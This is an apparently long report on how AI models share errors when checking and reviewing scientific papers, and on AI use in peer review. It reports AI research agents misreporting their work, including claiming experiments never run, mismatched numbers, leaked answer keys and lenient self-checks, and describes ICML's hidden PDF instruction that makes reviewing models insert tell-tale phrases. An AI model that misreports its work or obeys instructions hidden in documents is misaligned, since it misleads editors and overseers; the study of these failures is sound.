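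On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often. On the 71-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above average.

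Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which counts only agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3 percent. Their expected agreement would therefore be 65.3 percent. If they agree on 75 percent, their similarity score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The score would be 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher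 similarity to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

Faulty tests may explain part of this trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, on a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 models had answered wrongly. On one question all 37 chose the same option, and on six others 36 of them did. At least some of this agreement arose from flaws in the test. When the official answer to a question is wrong, two strong models can seem to share a mistake because both answered correctly. Such flaws matter more for better models. If 2 percent of a test's official answers are wrong, they could account for a twentieth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60 percent, but a third of those of a model that scores 94 percent.

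Models with more correlated errors can still fail together less often if each model is more accurate. Two models that are each wrong on 30 percent of questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on about 15 percent. If each is wrong on only 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 percent. However, the second model in the more accurate pair catches a slightly smaller share of the first one's errors (45 percent instead of 49).

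Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison across levels of capability with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the trend has continued.

Shared errors also distort grading, because a model doesn't catch mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the official answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent correct compared with 41 percent.

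### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli's May 2026 study measured the effective number of votes in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

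| Test | Effective votes of nine models | Effective votes of ten people | Accuracy of the models' majority | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 4.8 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 4.0 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, so even a unanimous panel can leave considerable doubt. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors slightly more correlated. Keeping only the best model from each family left a panel of seven that was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes.

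The comparison favors people because the majority of them defined the correct answer. A mistake that most people make counts as correct, so a panel of people can rarely be wrong together. If several models avoid that mistake, they count as sharing an error. Ambiguous items can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

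*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even larger gap for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research on different questions. Forecasters' errors also correlate partly because some events surprise everyone, and the size of this effect depends on the questions.

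Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which is roughly analogous to two referees passing the same bad paper. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. After an adjustment for some models' tendency to answer "yes" to almost everything, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. If their errors had been independent, they would have jointly accepted 9.3 percent. So in this test, ordinary inaccuracy accounts for most of the joint failures, and correlation adds 4 percentage points.

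This limits what an editor can gain by choosing a second model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true claim. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for models from different families. An editor who picks a less accurate model for variety could easily lose more than the small gain from using different families.

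Researchers can also detect shared errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions in what two models both accept. For example, if both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, Gorbett and colleagues used this method to show that at least 2 to 11 percent of the statements both models accepted were false. The actual figures were 8 to 37 percent. Most of the gap comes from cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

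### When a model checks its own answer

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have particular trouble catching their own errors. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session that didn't identify which model had written them.

All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the others'. Some models accept almost anything, and some write more plausible errors than others, so Jin and colleagues adjusted for both. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 60 percent of other models' wrong answers would accept between 78 and 93 percent of its own.

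When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0 percent of cases. A fresh attempt therefore may not be an independent check, even though the model can't be swayed by an answer it doesn't see.

A redesigned check worked better. The model solves the problem again and, if the two answers differ, names a visible feature that would settle which is right, such as the side of the body on which a shadow appears. In a new session, the model looks for that feature without seeing either answer. It then decides which answer the observation supports, and withdraws its approval if that isn't the original one.

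The redesigned check is more selective, but still far from reliable. On average, it lowered the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from about 73 to 40 percent. The study's averages imply that it also lowered the share of correct answers they accepted, from 84 to 62 percent.

These models are much smaller than the ones that now review papers, and they interpreted images. The odds ratios may be quite different for a large model that checks text.

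### One specification and 48 programs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. The program determines from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Most of the joint failures came from a few kinds of fault, notably in certain geometric calculations.

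In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to five agent products running 23 models in all, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a preliminary test and were then run on the million random inputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. The excess was much larger among programs written in the same language. Two or more Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about three expected if they had failed independently.

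Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether a circle of a given size can contain three points. The faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Using a different agent product or programming language often didn't prevent the mistake. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different products failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 pairs from the same product.

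Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173.

About 68 percent of the groups of three never failed, while the other 32 percent failed 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. A vote of three therefore removed mistakes that only one member had made, but not the circle mistake when two members shared it. A vote of all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because the 27 that never failed are a majority. A shared mistake makes a large panel fail only if at least half of its members make it, and an editor who sees only the votes can't tell when that has happened.

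### Where the shared mistakes come from

One cause of shared mistakes is that developers often build several models from the same base, which outsiders may not know. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. An editor who chooses models from different companies could therefore end up with two that are nearly identical.

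Similar training probably matters too. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards more similar errors was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse. Their study did not directly test Ghanem's suggestion that overlapping training text teaches models the same flaws. Goel and colleagues point out that a proper test of what similarity causes would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that yet.

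Some of the overlap also comes from differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theorem. Kohli estimated this contribution by sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them. On MNLI, the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges with the same error rates would have been, and difficulty explained only 7 percent of this gap. With a finer sorting, difficulty explained 13 to 34 percent of the gap across the three tests. These estimates may be too low, since an item that people find easy can be hard for a model.

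Finally, an ambiguous text can lead several checkers to make the same mistake. In the missile experiment, the specification left open how to test whether an angle exceeds a limit. Two mathematically equivalent methods gave different answers in close cases because of the program's rounding rule, and programs by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used a different method from the reference program's. Earlier research also found that ambiguous specifications were an important source of shared faults in programs written by people. Similarly, if a paper doesn't explain its treatment of missing data, several referees, human or machine, could make the same wrong assumption.

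### Disagreement is different from independence

Models often disagree about papers, as they did in Hamroun's test, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they judge independently. Two checkers can disagree constantly and still catch no more errors together than the better one catches alone.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same one-sentence prompt, found 11.9 percent. The two therefore differed on at least 48.6 percent of the errors. But GPT-5.5 may have found every error that Gemini found, in which case adding Gemini would have caught no more errors.

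An editor with several checkers needs to know what share of the errors all of them miss. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the models' accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine this share. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the errors, and any two of them miss a quarter together, as independent checkers would. The share that all three miss could still be zero, if each error is missed by exactly two checkers or by none, or a quarter, if each error is missed by exactly one checker or by all three.

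Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems with open-ended answers, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on about 2 percent.

When models had to write their own answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, 12.7 percent of the questions were missed by every model. When the same questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. With dozens of models choosing among four options, at least one will almost certainly pick the right answer, even if they are all guessing. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide gaps that all the models share. A referee has to notice problems without a list of options, so the open-ended results are the better guide to peer review.

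Two studies that used whole papers make it possible to calculate the share of errors that every system missed. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 24 papers from eight fields. Six models searched for the errors using the same software, which goes through a paper one passage at a time. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* pooled the reports of eleven systems on ten psychology papers.

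| | Six models, eight fields | Eleven systems, psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the best system | 71.6% | 71% |
| Found by at least one system | 83.3% | 93% |
| Missed by all | 16.7% | 7% |
| Missed by all if misses were independent | 0.7% | 0.02% |

The last row is the product of the systems' individual miss rates, which is the share of errors they would all miss if their misses were independent. In both studies, pooling the systems' findings caught errors that the best system had missed, so their misses did not overlap completely. But the share of errors that every system missed was far larger than independence would predict. Part of the excess must be due to errors that are hard for any reader to spot.

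The figure of 16.7 percent may be too high. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors. The calculation counts a miss even when a model correctly ignores an invalid error. All the models also followed the same list of checks, which may have led them to overlook the same things.

The benefit of pooling depends heavily on which model you add. In the same study, GPT-5.5 commented on an average of 6.4 paragraphs per paper that no other model had flagged, compared with only 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. Pooling also gives people more comments to read. In the psychology test, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and found 71 errors. The eleven systems together made about 364 comments per paper, including duplicates, and found 22 more errors.

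In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals, and the AI reviewers' points overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' did. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models tended to name the same limitations in papers on microbes and cancer, while experts named different, complementary ones. This overlap doesn't measure shared errors, because points that several models raise may all be correct. But it suggests that a panel made up only of models would examine a narrower range of problems.

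Running the same model again is cheaper than adding a different one, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. In the SPOT tests, models from early 2025 rarely found the same errors from one run to the next, so a second run could catch errors that the first had missed. In the psychology test, which used models from 2026, three further runs of the same model found no additional errors, although the test did not include settings that make a model's answers more varied. If the psychology result holds more widely, repeated runs of current models will find few errors that the first run missed.

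## When the paper being checked was written by AI

Most tests of AI referees and error checkers use papers written by people. These tests may overstate how reliable a checker is on papers written by an agent built on a similar model, because the two may make the same mistakes. But an agent can also provide a nearly complete record of its work, including scripts, output files and failed attempts, which few human authors have. A checker that uses this record can find faults that no one could find from the paper alone.

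### An agent as its own first referee

Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and set out what a successful follow-up would have to show. Each agent got the original papers with their code and data, had no time limit, and wrote one paper per problem. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether a paper truthfully describes the work behind it.

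Lee and colleagues made each agent the first referee of its own paper. Whenever an agent stopped, they restarted it and had it judge whether its submission was complete, for up to five rounds. They later read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its work too leniently, for example by treating a narrow test as proof that it had met a broad requirement.

In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to run a set of four experiments at each of two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program used the launch script's list of experiments, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Claude trusted this result in its later reviews.

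The checking program worked as written, but it had inherited the mistake it was supposed to catch. The same model could have found the gap by comparing the output files with the original plan. So a check's independence depends on what the checker compares the work with, as well as on which model does the checking.

### Faults that the manuscript hides

Of the 135 papers, 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded results, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two papers faked results outright, by presenting numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

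*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the verdicts and gives some typical examples. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. A referee who reads only the manuscript has no reason to doubt either number.

Some of these faults are minor, and a paper failed the integrity check if it broke any one of about 18 requirements. But this strict rule is not the main reason for the failures, since 104 of the 135 papers would still fail if meeting 90 percent of the requirements were enough to pass.

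Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results, 53 had no proper support in the agent's files. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After the researchers corrected for how they chose the sample, these misplaced numbers made up about four fifths of the unsupported ones. An agent writing up the breakfast study would make this mistake if it reported a 4-point difference in reading scores as the difference in maths.

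A checker that only searches the files for the number 4.0 would find it and pass the claim. A model that reads the context does better but is still unreliable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim along with the three best-matching entries from the files. It accepted about 95 percent of the properly supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

Faults in code can be just as invisible. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes Agents4Science as the first conference with AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. The conference published a code audit that found one such fault. According to its *Audit Summary*, the evaluation script skipped the first two of a trained network's three layers, so the reported results may not reflect what the network had learned.

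### Selecting results after the fact

A paper can also mislead when every number in it is real and correctly placed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a study from the first idea to the finished paper. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have been trained on it.

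Both systems ran several experiments and used an internal score to choose which to report. The score depended partly on results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside for the final evaluation. The systems tended to choose experiments that did well on the test data, even when their results on the other data were weak.

Suppose a system tests 20 versions of a method on 1,000 problems each, and every version's true success rate is 70 percent. Chance typically moves a measured score by about 1.4 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 72.7 percent, so a paper that reports only the winner will show an improvement of almost three points that doesn't exist. Rerunning the winner's code on the same test data would give the same score, so a referee would need the record of the other 19 versions to see that the winner was selected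 from 20 attempts.

The two systems also sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. But Luo and colleagues found that neither system used the test data during training, and neither seemed to pick a measure of success because it made the results look good.

### The case for handing over the logs

Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether a study contained one of these faults. Given only the paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) quotes later figures from this work of 53.7 percent for the paper alone and 81.5 percent with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for research done by AI systems.

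The review article *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a project called ResearchArena. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also drew on the underlying files, and a separate review by people, showed that these scores were too high.

Even 81.5 percent is too low for automatic rejection. If such faults were rare, most flags would again be false alarms, so someone would still have to check the evidence behind each one.

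The logs also come from the system being checked. *Into the Unknown* required each agent to submit records such as training logs and a plan written before the experiments, but 128 of the 135 submissions did not meet the requirements for files or records. An author could delete unsuccessful runs to hide them, so logs that the computing platform writes automatically would be more useful to a journal than logs the agent compiles.

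Some developers already check the underlying records in their own reviews. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that produced 166 papers, asks reviewers to check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output. Google Research's *Science One Framework* compares every claim with its declared source and rewrites claims that go beyond the evidence.

### What 936 agents caught by reading and by running code

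The largest observation of agents as both authors and reviewers comes from a preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) dates the preprint to November 19, 2026, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so if authors and reviewers had been paired at random, both would have run on Claude about 44 percent of the time.

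One laboratory founded a journal with AI agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor could therefore learn almost nothing from an objection about whether a draft was still broken. The corrected versions openly disclosed the limitation, which a referee may reasonably mention, but an editor needs to know whether the authors dealt with it.

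When the referees stopped work because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers in it, and withdrew it. With the leak removed, its reported accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The agent could evidently find its own mistake once it knew what kind to look for. Some apparent shared blind spots may therefore come from agents not checking, which better instructions could fix.

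The referees' written criticisms became much more useful when a guest editor tested them, turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned a study's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49 percent), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20 percent). The referees' judgments of severity were therefore somewhat informative, but an editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a headline conclusion.

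Running code helps less when the fault is in the interpretation. Agents that recomputed main findings from the saved output reproduced every claim they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported a nonsignificant result, 68 percent treated it as proof that no effect existed. A small breakfast study that finds a difference of 2 points, with a plausible range from −5 to 9, has not shown that breakfast makes no difference. If the paper claimed that it had, running the code would not reveal the error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports the same pattern in a trial on 72 student projects, where agents reliably caught faults in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

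Yue Shen's team in a protein design competition gave one agent the role of reviewer. According to Torres's summary of Shen's account, this helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) combines two precautions by using a reviewer from another model family and having it rerun each study from its records before the author agent revises the paper.

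### When the judge is also one of the authors

GPT-6 Astra, which judged the papers in *Into the Unknown*, was also one of the nine authors. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had six passes, Claude Opus 5.5 had four, and the other six agents had none. We would expect this result if GPT-6 Astra were the most careful author, but also if it were lenient towards its own work.

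The scientists who proposed the problems each read three of the AI-written follow-ups to their own paper, which provides some evidence about the judge, GPT-6 Astra. The judge's verdicts agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. But the judge had found that no paper fully met the scientists' standards, so this agreement mainly shows that its failing verdicts were justified. The scientists answered questions about the papers but did not check the integrity verdicts against the files.

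Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the judge more directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers with the same instructions. The table shows the average share of integrity requirements that each judge marked as broken.

| Developer of the author agent | Papers | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
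| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The OpenAI agents' lead is probably real. Claude found fewer faults in their papers, whereas it should have found more if GPT-6 Astra had been biased in their favor. A program that traces numbers without using a model also found their results by far the easiest to trace, although it covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

Measured in percentage points, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that this could be favouritism, but the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The OpenAI papers' failure rate was also only 3.5 percent to begin with, so it couldn't fall by 8 points. In relative terms, Claude reduced that rate by more than it reduced Anthropic's.

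The number of papers that passed depended on the judge. Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and they gave the same verdict on 22. Nobody has settled which judge was right about the other eight. The figure of 114 failures comes from one judge, and a more lenient one would probably have reported fewer. Neither count includes faults that both judges missed.

### Higher scores for AI-written papers

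Machine referees may also score AI-written papers too highly even when they miss no errors. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had two DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. GPT-5.5 then played the referees and the area chair. It gave the AI-written papers significantly higher scores, but human reviewers did not share this preference.

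To save money, Li and colleagues had the DeepSeek models predict results instead of running experiments, and capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human papers. GPT-5.5 therefore gave higher scores to papers with made-up results than to papers reporting real ones. A referee would have found that there were no experiment logs if they had asked for them.

GPT-5.5 can't have been favouring its own writing, because another company's models wrote the papers. Referees built on two other models showed the same pattern. Human papers also scored higher after a model had polished them, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from style. The study used only 100 human papers, all about machine learning, and the models that wrote the AI papers are now well over a year old. A paper by a current agent that runs its experiments might deserve a higher score.

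The most favourable finding about the 936 agents, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), is that they produced more rigorous research than humans. But according to Maier, the ratings came from two Gemini models that read only the text of 202 agent studies and matching human preprints. The agent studies scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. Their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. That laboratory's papers may be more rigorous, but readers with access to the code would have to confirm it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also reports that machine referees have accepted unsound AI-written papers.

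### What a count of errors means when a model does the counting

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built their CRED benchmark, which measures how well models find errors, to check the output of their own Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE). Between January and April 2026, APE generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies around the world. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the questions, downloaded public data, ran the analyses and wrote the papers. Eleven models from seven companies reviewed the work, and no model evaluated its own.

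Checking 1,000 papers by hand would have cost too much, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had models scan them all for errors. By September 2026 they had finished the scans but were still analysing the results. Any count of errors from such a scan depends on how often the models are wrong.

If a checker reports a severe error in 800 of 1,000 papers, and it flags 90 percent of the papers that have one, the actual number of papers with severe errors depends on how often it flags a sound paper.

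| Sound papers wrongly flagged | Papers that really have a severe error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 889 |
| 50% | 750 |
| 70% | 500 |

If a checker tests each paper for 60 kinds of error, and each test independently has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 70 percent of sound papers. A long list of possible errors can therefore make nearly every paper look faulty, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the checker reports an error in all 1,000 papers, we can't tell from that total whether any of them are sound.

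Shared mistakes, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Suppose the checker wrongly flags half of the sound papers, but flags only 80 percent of the faulty ones instead of 90, because it misses some errors that it would have made too. The same 800 flags would then mean that all 1,000 papers have a severe error, rather than 750. Measuring recall on planted errors can't rule this out, because those errors may differ from the ones Claude makes when it writes a paper.

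The number of discrepancies flagged in AI-written papers would be easier to interpret alongside the number for human-written papers. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged discrepancies in 78 percent of articles from leading economics journals, so a high count for AI-written papers would not necessarily mean that AI did worse. If the same checker scanned both kinds of paper and were equally reliable on both, its mistakes would affect both counts in the same way. But a model may miss more errors in papers written by a similar model. Economists could test for this by searching a random sample of each kind for errors, without seeing the checker's reports, and then comparing how much the checker missed in each.

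## How far human referees still judge independently of the models

A journal that sends a paper to three referees hopes for three separate judgements. If all three submit the same model's output as their own reviews, the journal gets little more than one judgement and has no way of knowing it. AAAI labelled its AI reports, so readers could tell them apart from the human reviews. When referees use a model privately, their reviews are unlabelled, and researchers have to infer from the text how often this happens.

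### How many reviews are AI-written

The 21 percent figure that Baumann and colleagues used for ICLR 2026 is based on labels from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text. Its classifier, EditLens, labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random across papers with four reviews each, about one paper in five got two or more.

Classifiers of this kind learn from examples which patterns of wording distinguish AI text from human text. EditLens sorts texts into five classes, from fully human through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. Pangram ran it on peer reviews from 2022, when few reviewers could have used a language model. It misclassified about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. The company benefits from reporting low error rates, but a NeurIPS post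 about AI-generated position papers also mentions audits of Pangram's software that found false positives in less than 0.1 percent of cases. At that rate, at most about 76 of the ICLR reviews would be wrongly flagged.

The 21 percent is an estimate of how many reviews a model worded, and the share in which a model also supplied the opinions may be lower. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. A referee may also write down their own opinion as notes and have a model turn the notes into prose.

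The practice extends beyond one conference. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) cites a study that found almost no AI-generated reviews before 2022, but about 20 percent at ICLR and 12 percent at Nature Communications in 2025. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) classified 20.9 percent of NeurIPS reviews as AI-aided in 2024 and 16.9 percent in 2025, so the share is not rising everywhere. Surveys give higher figures because they count every kind of use. In one survey that Verma cites, more than half of researchers said they used AI tools when reviewing.

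### What the rules allow

Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| The venue runs AI reviews itself | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that allow reviewers some uses of models mostly allow help with language, so the model may improve the wording but the opinions should come from the reviewer. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some uses, 15 forbid uploading the manuscript, which mainly protects confidentiality. ICLR lets reviewers use models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. Disclosure is especially useful for judging independence, because an editor who knows that two reviewers used a model can give less weight to their agreement.

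*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) concludes that the spread of policies on reviewers' use of language models is better documented than their effectiveness. The best evidence comes from ICML 2026, which ran two policies side by side. The conservative policy barred reviewers from using language models at all. The permissive one, set out in ICML's *LLM Policy*, let them use models to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review.

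### Catching reviewers who broke the ban

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a person would not see but a model would read. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, which the organisers had picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had read the PDF. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review.

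The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use a model. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected those 497 papers. It also deleted the flagged reviews.

The flagged reviews were only about 1.5 percent of those written under the ban. Reviewers could avoid being flagged by rewriting the model's text or removing the instruction, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Two other measures suggest much wider use of models. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used one. The team also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's software, which classified only 52 percent of those for papers under the ban as human-written and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

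The true rate of violations is probably between 1.5 and 48 percent. The survey left out reviewers the watermark had caught, and reviewers with top ratings were overrepresented among respondents, so 22.5 percent may be too low. 48 percent may be too high because the ban exempted inadvertent use of AI in spelling and grammar checkers, which could leave traces in the text.

Of the reviewers who reported using a model under either policy, 74 percent had it polish their text and 67 percent used it to understand the paper. Fewer said they had let it do some of the judging. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2 percent) or identifying strengths and weaknesses (14.8 percent). The written rules did not cover checking technical correctness, which 40.7 percent reported.

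If these answers are honest, most referees who use a model still form much of their opinion themselves. But even a model that only helps a referee understand a paper can influence the verdict. If a model's summary of the breakfast study leaves out the pupils who missed the test, a referee who relies on the summary has little reason to ask about them.

### Whether AI help changes scores and decisions

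According to Văduva and colleagues, a study of ICLR 2024 found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores and raised borderline papers' chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found no significant effect at NeurIPS in 2024 or 2025, where ratings in AI-assisted reviews were within about 0.02 points of the others. In both studies, reviewers chose whether to use AI, so any difference could come from the kind of reviewer who uses it.

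Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning policies at random. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

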